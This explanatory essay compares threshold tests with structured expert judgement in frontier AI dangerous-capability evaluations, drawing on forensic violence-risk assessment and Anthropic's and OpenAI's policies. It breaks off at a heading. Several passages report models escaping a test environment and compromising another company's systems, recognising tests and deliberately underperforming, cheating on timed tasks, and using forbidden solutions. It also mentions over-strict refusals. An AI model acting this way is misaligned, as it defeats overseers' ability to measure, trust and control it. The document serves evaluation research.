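# Structured judgement and threshold tests in dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier AI models

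## What is a threshold test, and what is structured judgement?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, run dangerous-capability evaluations to measure whether a new model could give someone substantial help in causing mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The result informs a decision about whether the company can release the model with its ordinary protections or must first add stronger ones, such as filters on certain questions or limits on who may use it. A threshold test settles that decision by a fixed rule, under which a score past a chosen point brings in the stronger safeguards. The alternative is structured judgement, in which trained people weigh a set list of evidence and give a reasoned verdict. Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess whether an offender or a patient is likely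 to become violent, have faced the same choice for decades and have tested both methods far more thoroughly than AI developers have.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. It runs on the same weights (the learned numbers that fix a network's behaviour) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses fewer questions on topics that can be used for both science and harm, and only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI had set 80% as the mark for "High" capability on a test of questions about biological risk. The model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts was right for 78.3% of the questions. Because safety training may hide knowledge that the model has, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal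 as a correct answer, and that score was 85.0%. With this adjustment the model passed the marks on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it in the High class, one level below the top.

Whether the model was above or below the threshold on the biological-risk test therefore depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The other biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include questions on laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting. OpenAI cautions that its tests measure particular abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

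### Gathering evidence, combining it, deciding

OpenAI took three separate steps here. It gathered evidence by choosing tests, running them and deciding how to score a refusal. It combined the four results into one classification. Then it decided to release the model only to approved customers. People often fail to distinguish these steps when they call an evaluation "quantitative" or "a matter of judgement", though either description may fit one step but not another.

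The psychologist Paul Meehl drew the distinction in 1954, in the book that opened the long dispute over clinical and statistical prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) restates it by separating the kind of data from the way they are combined. A clinician can form an impression from exact test scores, and a clerk can put a clinician's impressions into a formula. The paper's example of the latter is a 1941 scale for predicting which schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Raters scored 30 items from social history and psychiatric examination, some as interpretive as whether the patient had a psychoanalytic "anal" or "oral" character. Much of this evidence was subjective, but a fixed set of weights turned the ratings into a prediction, so nobody had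 discretion over how to combine them. Among the 56 patients who went into remission, the scale was right for 90% and the psychiatric staff for 52%.

AI evaluators often do the opposite and combine precise measurements informally. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two items from OpenAI's account of a later model. One is a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The other is the verdict of two experts in pandemic science, who tried to draw dangerous ideas out of the model and found that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Neither result can trigger a fixed rule, because OpenAI has not yet set a threshold of concern for the test and the verdict has no score, so someone has to weigh them. OpenAI could still have used the experts in Meehl's way, by asking them for a rating on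 a scale and deciding beforehand which rating would trigger stronger safeguards.

In the last step, the people accountable for the consequences decide what to do with the model. At OpenAI, a model needs a safety review before it moves to its next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations and a board committee may oversee them. Decision-makers consider benefits and drawbacks as well as test results, so they can accept a classification and still disagree about what the company should do.

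### Four methods compared

In unstructured judgement, the assessor picks the evidence, weighs it and reaches an opinion from experience. An actuarial instrument leaves the assessor almost no discretion, because it has fixed items and a fixed rule for adding them up, and the probability of the outcome comes from past cases with the same score. The sociologist Burgess built an early one in 1928 from the records of 3,000 Illinois offenders. It counted how many of 21 factors favoured an offender's success on parole.

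Structured professional judgement (SPJ) fixes the list of factors and leaves the conclusion open. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) describes the procedure. The rater collects background information and uses written definitions to score each factor as absent, partly present or present. The rater may then add factors specific to the case, and writes a "formulation", which explains how the factors could combine to produce violence and often includes scenarios of who might be at risk and when. Finally, the rater gives an overall rating of low, medium or high risk, along with a plan for managing the risk. The rater does not have to add up the scores, and one serious factor can be enough for a high rating.

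Critics have objected to that freedom. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (2021), which favours the method, reports the criticism that evaluators using SPJ combine their data informally when they turn findings into a formulation, a step Meehl wanted done by formula.

A threshold test is a rule that decides the classification solely by whether a score is above or below a fixed cut-off. The table shows where each method uses a rule and where it relies on a person's judgement.

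| Method | Gathering evidence | Combining it | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured judgement | Assessor chooses what to look at | Assessor's overall impression | Assessor's opinion |
| SPJ | Set list; trained rater scores each factor | Rater's reasoning, no formula | Reasoned final rating, with a plan |
| Actuarial instrument | Fixed items, fixed scoring | Fixed rule, often a sum | Probability from past cases; someone must still say how high is too high |
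| Threshold test | Fixed test, fixed scoring | One score, or a fixed rule for several | The cut-off settles the class |

Real tools do not always fit a single row. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, describe a continuum of structure. Some instruments on it combine the factors by rule but advise a professional to review the result, because a rare fact about the person that no list includes may matter. A departure from the rule's result is called an override. Skeem and Monahan add that little is known about how often clinicians override the result or how they justify doing so.

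Threshold tests and actuarial instruments both follow fixed rules, so they are easy to confuse. Grove and Meehl count even a single measurement with an arbitrary cut-off as "mechanical" prediction. But a cut-off alone only sorts people into classes, while an actuarial instrument also shows how often people in each class went on to do what is being predicted. A legislature can combine the two. Virginia's law on the commitment of sexually violent predators names an instrument and the score a person must reach before the case goes further.

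### Thresholds in words, in scores and in risk

The word "threshold" has several meanings. A capability threshold is a level of ability, usually described in words, at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of its High level: capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The definition includes no score, and two careful readers could disagree about whether a given model meets it.

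A cut-off on a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a score, leaves much less room for such disagreement. OpenAI calls its cut-offs "indicative thresholds" and defines them as performance levels, set in advance, that indicate a model "may have reached a capability threshold". One example is the 80% mark for GPT-Rosalind-6. By this definition, a score of 85% is a sign that the model may be at the High level, but people still have to decide whether it is. In a pure threshold test, the score alone would determine whether the model was at that level.

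A risk threshold limits the harm itself, stated as likelihood and severity. In its simplest form risk is the product of the two:

expected harm = probability of the event × severity of the event

A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an accident that kills 50,000 people gives an expected harm of five deaths a year, the same as five certain deaths a year. This is one reason to state likelihood and severity separately and not only their product. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of thresholds used in other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. OpenAI's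 framework gives "millions of deaths" as a possible severity but states no probability.

Thresholds can also be based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues regard compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

They recommend that a company first decide how much risk it can accept, then work out what level of capability would take a model past that limit. In practice the company would monitor capability, because risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to base decisions on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capability thresholds are already the most common kind in company frameworks, but it concedes that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk. A benchmark cut-off is even less direct, because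 it is a proxy for capability.

A test score can be far from the capability it is meant to measure, as shown by two studies that CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) compares. In the first, people without expertise who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. That is a large uplift, the term for how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The second study put 153 participants in a real laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage procedure. It doesn't show that today's models give no help, because it used models from mid-2025 and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, but it does show that results on written protocols cannot substitute for results in the laboratory.

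Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, before any adjustment for refusals, on the biological-risk questions on which GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. The two have the same weights, so the gap presumably reflects which questions each product will answer rather than what the network has learned. A model can therefore be more capable than its score suggests. Infobae reports that OpenAI corrected Astra's result on another biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had web search during the test and the models in the comparison did not.

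### Two kinds of error

Any method that sorts cases into dangerous and safe will label some safe cases dangerous and some dangerous cases safe. Roychowdhury and Adshead give a worked example with 1,000 psychiatric patients, of whom 100 will be violent.

| | Violent (100) | Not violent (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 90 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Rated low risk | 10 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

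Sensitivity is the share of violent patients whom the assessment rates high risk, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-violent patients whom it does not rate high risk, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Only half of the 180 people rated high risk will be violent, because the base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs in the whole population, is 10%. Non-violent patients so outnumber violent ones that the 10% of them wrongly rated high risk come to 90 people, as many as the violent patients correctly identified. Roychowdhury and Adshead liken the 50% to tossing a coin, but this understates the assessment's value, because only 10% of a group chosen by coin toss would be violent.

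Lowering the cut-off catches more of the 100 but wrongly flags more of the 900, and raising it does the reverse. Researchers therefore often report discrimination, which is how well a tool ranks people who will be violent above those who will not, regardless of the cut-off. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen violent person scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% probability turn out to be violent. A tool can rank people well but be poorly calibrated, for example if all its probabilities are too high.

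For an AI model, the columns would be "has the dangerous capability" and "lacks it". A false positive puts heavy restrictions on a model that could not have helped anyone do serious harm, which hinders legitimate researchers. Over-strict safeguards have already caused wrongful refusals, and Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce them, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A false negative releases a capable model under ordinary protections. If Anthropic's own account is right, there are real people who might exploit such a model. The company said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

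At worst, a false negative does far more harm than a false positive, and the harm is much harder to undo. The two errors also harm different people. In psychiatry, Roychowdhury and Adshead note, a missed case exposes professionals to investigations and hostile scrutiny, while a false alarm harms patients. An AI company is in nearly the reverse position, because it loses customers through a false alarm, while most of the damage from a missed capability would fall on outsiders.

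Missing a dangerous capability is worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason to prefer sensitive tests. A rule-out test is sensitive because it is easy. A model that fails it after serious elicitation very probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing is little evidence that a model has it. The test stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that models score so high that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones.

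### Why forensic psychology, and where the comparison fails

Insurers and weather forecasters also turn evidence into probabilities, but they deal with large pools of customers or with events that recur every week. A forensic assessor must decide about one person, and the outcome to be avoided is severe and fairly uncommon. An AI developer with a new model is in much the same position. Forensic assessors have also had to answer the objection that statistics about a group cannot support a useful estimate for one member of it. AI developers may face this "group objection" too. It arises from the problem of the reference class, which is how to choose the past cases that should supply the probability for a new one.

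Mechanical rules are also attractive because of their record against human judgement. Grove and Meehl drew on 136 studies in forensic work, medicine, education and employment that compared the two on the same cases. Human judges did clearly better in eight of them. Most of that literature concerns unstructured judgement, but psychologists have since also compared SPJ with actuarial tools.

All of those studies needed outcomes, which researchers could get by following parolees or patients for some years and finding out who had been violent. They could then fill in the four cells of the count table. Even within forensic work, the choice of method seems to differ where outcomes are scarce. *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?* (2022) observes that scholars of violent radicalisation have largely overlooked or discarded actuarial assessment, and one likely reason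 is the small number of attacks to learn from.

Most kinds of AI catastrophe have never happened, so there is no outcome data for them. The Frontier Model Forum gives the lack of historical data as one reason why AI developers cannot simply copy aviation's risk thresholds. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project or released a pathogen. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because incidents can be counted. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken out of their test environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In biology, developers can run uplift trials with real participants, which measure capability more directly than benchmarks do. But nobody can calculate the sensitivity of an 80%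 cut-off, or the probability of harm above it, because that would require a set of past models, some followed by catastrophe and some not.

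## How are benchmark thresholds used to clear frontier models, and where do they fail?

AI developers have no past catastrophes to calibrate a threshold against, so they have to defend it by argument. With a rule-out test, they argue that a model lacks the dangerous capability because it failed the test.

### The steps of a rule-out

Developers start with a threat, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon, and ask what a model would have to do to give that person serious help. They choose a test task that is either a necessary part of that help or easier than it, and set a cut-off low enough that a dangerous model would almost certainly score above it. Testers then elicit the highest score they can, often over repeated attempts. If that score is below the cut-off, the developer treats the model as lacking the capability until the next round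 of tests.

The argument for clearing a model is that a dangerous model would pass the test, this model did not pass, and so this model is not dangerous. The first premise holds only if the task is necessary for the harm, testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could, and the model was trying. The model also must not improve much before the next round of testing, whether through more training or through better tools around it.

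Repeated attempts make the test more sensitive. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 89% chance in thirty. Counting a single success as a pass suits a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability, since an attacker can also try again, but a pass may then reflect an ability the model shows only occasionally.

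Some tests have two cut-offs. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the technical report published with the model) describes two long virology tasks that cover both workflow design and laboratory protocols. They help determine whether a model needs "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous biology questions and security against theft of the model's weights. A score below 50% rules out the need for these protections, a score above 80% establishes it, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. The best of five attempts by Opus 4.6 scored 79% on a task about influenza and 90% on one about a SARS coronavirus. Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place, so the open question was whether the model needed the stronger ASL-4 protections.

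### Why fix the cut-off in advance?

An outsider needs little more than the test and access to the model to check a result against a fixed cut-off, even if they disagree with where the cut-off is set. For example, several major developers use the same virology test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which the model must pick out every correct statement about a text and an image. Human experts average 22.1% on it, and Anthropic uses that average as its cut-off. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, which is above the cut-off.

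A judgement takes far more work to check than a benchmark threshold. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on material that few outsiders will ever get: passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of the company's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions.

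Cut-offs fixed before the result is known also make it harder for a developer with a stake in that result to explain it away. Under Anthropic's older policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company admitted this gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing. Anthropic set its criteria in advance for a trial with 20 people who had doctorates in molecular biology, some working with a model and some with only the internet. It registered that concern would require both a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was likely to succeed. Readers may think the second condition too demanding,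 but they can see that Anthropic set it before the scores came in.

The third advantage is predictability. If a company publishes its cut-offs, customers, rivals and governments can work out what it will do when a model reaches them. Without cut-offs, this is harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks developers for strong arguments about safety instead of a set list of tests, and concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

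### Anthropic's move from numbers to words

The first version of that policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, came out in September 2023. One of its triggers for ASL-3 was a model showing "early signs" of being able to replicate itself autonomously, defined as succeeding on 50% of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours.

In its evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus the following year, Anthropic called the same 50% a "yellow line", its term for the score past which testers can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. The "red line" is the capability itself. Critics objected that under the 2023 policy a model that reached 50% was an ASL-3 model, with no further judgement to make. Anthropic's side replied that only the label had changed. The policy was unclear. It defined the level by the 50% rate, but an appendix described its five tasks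 as placeholders that would probably change a great deal, which left open which tasks the rate applied to. One critic withdrew the complaint after others pointed this out.

The October 2024 version turned the autonomy trigger into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for ASL-3. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. An analyst at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, objected that thresholds without numbers make it easy to shift the standard as models improve.

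| Version | What would cross the autonomy or AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 50% success on autonomy tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours |
| October 2024 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or a dramatic acceleration in scaling, put at about 1,000-fold in a year |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities as separate thresholds, "AI R&D-4" and "AI R&D-5" |
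| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress, plausibly through automated research |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not reach AI R&D-4. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". In the system card, it called it highly probable that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both AI R&D thresholds with a single one, which Williams and Freund note was Anthropic's previous definition of the higher threshold. Version 3.0 also removed the requirement to write an affirmative case at the lower threshold.

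This does not prove that Anthropic dropped the lower threshold because a model was about to reach it. The company gave other reasons for the rewrite, chiefly that it could not hold back alone while competitors went ahead, and it began to publish regular Risk Reports that cover some of the same issues. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that admitting such limits was better than leaving promises in place that the company would not honour. Still, a threshold does little to constrain a developer who can replace it as models approach it.

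The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. To meet the current threshold, a model must let a well-resourced team do what otherwise requires one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic made the change in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was worried about. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it then concluded that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the threshold. Under the old wording, concluding that the models may give significant uplift would have come close to establishing that they met it.

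Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. Both companies also define their levels in words, and OpenAI's benchmark thresholds, such as the one for GPT-Rosalind-6, are only indicative. Google DeepMind pairs its "critical capability levels" with early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches them. At all three companies, a high score leads people to examine the model more closely and then decide how to classify it.

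### Saturation

By the time of Opus 4.6, most of Anthropic's automated tests could no longer clear a model for AI R&D-4. The system card gives these results:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (hard subset of SWE-bench Verified) | More than 22.5 of 45 problems, on average | 21.24 |
| Speeding up low-level code ("kernels") | 100× | Mean above 100×; best 190× or 427×, depending on the tools |
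| Forecasting time series, hard variant | Error of 5.3 or lower | 5.86 |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 in two variants |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 98.2% of basic cases, 65.8% of complex ones |
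| Small research projects, weighted average | 0.6 | 0.612 |

The formal cut-off for the kernel evaluation was 100×, although the system card also mentions a 300× "threshold". The 300× figure is Anthropic's estimate of what a human expert could achieve in about 40 hours. Its estimates for about eight hours and one hour are 200× and 4×. Opus 4.6 reached 427× with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and at best 190× with the standard one. It therefore beat the cut-off with both scaffolds, but beat the 40-hour estimate only with the experimental one.

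The bug-fixing test belongs to the checkpoint, the lowest threshold, yet it is one of the few tests whose cut-off the model did not reach. The model just missed that cut-off but passed most of the tests for a harder threshold, which suggests that the tests don't lie on a single scale of difficulty.

These scores meant that the tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. They did not show that it could, because passing a rule-out test proves little. Anthropic described itself as being in a "gray zone", said it would probably discontinue most of the tests, and based its decision mainly on a survey of sixteen staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release under ASL-3 protections but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down.

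The tests were even less useful for assessing later models. In *Section 2*, hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card report that the model exceeded top human performance on every automated research task. In August 2026, Anthropic assessed an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer showed gains in capability.

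A saturated suite can still show that one model is weaker than another, and Anthropic has used it that way. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the model did not cross the research threshold because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. The inference is reasonable if Mythos 5 is itself below the threshold, but a saturated suite cannot establish that. Claude Opus 5's research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5, so Anthropic had to add a direct claim that Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's research staff.

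Clearing each model by comparing it with the last one can also miss a large increase in capability that builds up through small steps. Anthropic makes this point about a set of creative biology questions, on which a sample of biologists with doctorates scored 14% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. For that reason, it does not treat the set as strong evidence for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

### The weak link between a test and real harm

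Scores on these questions would be hard to interpret even if no model had ever saturated a test. Anthropic expects that a model that does badly on them could not help design a new weapon, but it does not know what score should cause concern. It is also unsure how uplift in any of its biology tests translates into uplift in the world, and its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model. The laboratory trial and the protocol study described earlier reached very different results, which gives a sense of how wide the gap between test uplift and real-world uplift may be.

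Tests with human participants are closer to the real situation, but their results also depend on conditions unrelated to the model. In one of Anthropic's trials, experts with doctorates write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count critical failures out of a possible 18. Groups with Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, those with Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6, and those with Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6. Opus 4.6 seems to have been less useful than Opus 4.5, but some of the difference may come from the time allowed, and the averages alone are not enough to tell how much.

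Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether a model can run a manipulation campaign. A variant that does not refuse requests scored within the range associated with the company's second tier of concern. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but the developer could have raised them before running the test. A threshold rule has little effect on the decision if the developer can raise such objections afterwards.

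### Leaked test items

If test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. Anthropic had to correct its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had stated that the model was trained only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. Anthropic had used a mixture of the public training and test items. The published scores came from a semi-private set on which Anthropic had not trained, so the error did not affect them. For Mythos Preview, hugobowne notes in *Section 6* that Anthropic left out one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination, while the gains on SWE-bench remained after every filter for memorised answers.

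These are tests of general ability, but leaks would affect dangerous-capability tests in the same way. Leaks raise scores, which is the safer error when a test is used to rule out a capability, because it may lead to unnecessary safeguards but won't clear a dangerous model. However, inflated scores also reach the threshold sooner, after which the test can no longer rule out the capability and the developer has to rely on less exact evidence.

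### Poor elicitation, and models that recognise tests

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, making a capable model look safe. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. One of its researchers later said that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better technique would not have pushed them over.

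That defence works only while the distance is large, and better elicitation can reduce it substantially. In the kernel test, a change of scaffold raised the same model's result from 190× to 427×. Hugobowne's notes list a best result of 252× for the older Opus 4.5, so anyone who had only the standard score for Opus 4.6 might have thought the new model was worse. Attackers or other companies can keep improving scaffolds after the developer finishes testing. Anthropic took the 427× result as a sign that current tools were limiting some of the model's ability.

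More effort by the testers does not help if the model recognises the test and does badly on purpose. A refusal is easy to see, and Anthropic monitors for refusals in its cyber tests, but a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Failure would then no longer be evidence of inability, which is the basis for ruling out a dangerous capability. In its current policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard on sabotage by AI systems, partly because these systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also asks for outside reviewers who know how evaluations can mislead.

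### When the score itself rests on a judgement

Scoring can require as much judgement as interpretation does. METR's time horizon is one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

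In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. If a company had set its cut-off at 40 hours, a working week, the model would have been below it on the first count and above it on the other two.

When a model passes a test by taking a shortcut, the run can reasonably be scored as a failure or a success. The model has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have taken the shortcut only because one was available, and an attacker would not care how it got the result. A developer could write the scoring rule before the test, but this only makes the judgement earlier, and the rule may not cover what the model does. A model may also break the rules it is given, as Opus 4.6 did when it consistently used solutions that Anthropic had explicitly forbidden in two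 parts of a kernel test.

The horizon is also less reliable when a model completes nearly all the tasks. The task length at which the model would succeed half the time is then longer than any task in the set, so the estimate depends on a handful of results and the assumed shape of the curve. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are well above that. Even for earlier models, METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent values by up to 20%.

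Anthropic's single score for its set of small research projects also depends on judgement. It is a weighted average, and the weights reflect how good the company thinks each task is and how well the task covers important research skills. Anthropic calls the line between weak and strong performance subjective. Opus 4.6 passed that line by 0.012, a margin that slightly different weights might have eliminated.

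### Can better cut-offs solve the problem?

Defenders of threshold tests can answer that saturation is a reason to write harder tests. Some tests are not yet saturated. One tests whether a model can design DNA fragments that both work and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening, and no Claude model in the Opus 4.6 system card could reliably do both.

Failing a test rules out a dangerous capability only if the test is no harder than causing the harm itself. As tests get harder, a model that fails one may still be dangerous. For its virology trial, for example, Anthropic had earlier said that an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of growing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considers closer to what people encounter when they carry out a complex protocol in the laboratory. The groups using Opus 4.6 averaged above both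 thresholds, so the change did not affect their result. But a future group averaging three failures would raise an alarm under the old threshold and not under the new one. If the experts are wrong about which mistakes matter, the new threshold could clear a dangerous model.

Engineers traditionally handle this sort of doubt with a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a sixfold buffer, so that a model that passed its safety tests would still need further scaling before it became dangerous. The company found that it could not establish this buffer with any confidence. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to do so and relied on rough predictions. The 2024 policy dropped the figure on the grounds that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Models also enter a wide margin long before they are dangerous, and the developer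 then needs some other method to tell how far into it they are.

The most promising response is to set the threshold on a measured outcome. Anthropic's current research threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and the policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, giving an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). No model can saturate this measure, and it is close to Anthropic's underlying concern that AI could speed up its own development until nobody can keep track of the risks.

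The threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, not of researchers' productivity. hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models* summarises Anthropic's view that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the rate of progress, because extra effort brings diminishing returns. Anthropic has revised the wording twice since February 2026, in April to make clear that it meant progress rather than productivity, and in July to address the case where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant or falls for other reasons. The threshold would not be crossed in that case. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

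A measured outcome also arrives late, because a doubled pace of progress shows up only once the acceleration is under way. A rule-out test is supposed to give warning before a model can do harm. The policy tries to address this by also counting a doubling that Anthropic expects, which means the rule again relies partly on forecasts. Someone must also decide whether automation plausibly explains the change, or whether more staff and computing power do.

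In August 2026 Anthropic reported, using its own data, that Claude was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of the Risk Reports since April, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not done so.

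## What happens when expert judgement decides instead?

Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the tests meant to show that a model could not do a junior researcher's job, so Anthropic surveyed sixteen of its technical employees and reported the results in February 2026. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher, a grade the company calls L4. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

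Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a model able to replace a colleague, such as that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

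Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This time the company recruited from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic conceded that people who have used a model less have less basis for an opinion about it. It set no pass mark in advance, but expected that a model at the threshold would get many yes answers across most of the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. They had a report on the model's capabilities and an internal team's critique of it. The process had several stages, but no set list of factors and no rule for weighing the answers, so it was closer to unstructured judgement than to SPJ.

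The staff's written comments are more informative than the count. Some said that the model could finish a week of L4 work in less than a day with some hand-holding. They also said that it lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise a plan when new information came in, and lost track of context in large codebases. Staff estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. When Anthropic looked at how employees used the model, it found many real research tasks that the model had failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

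### METR's review

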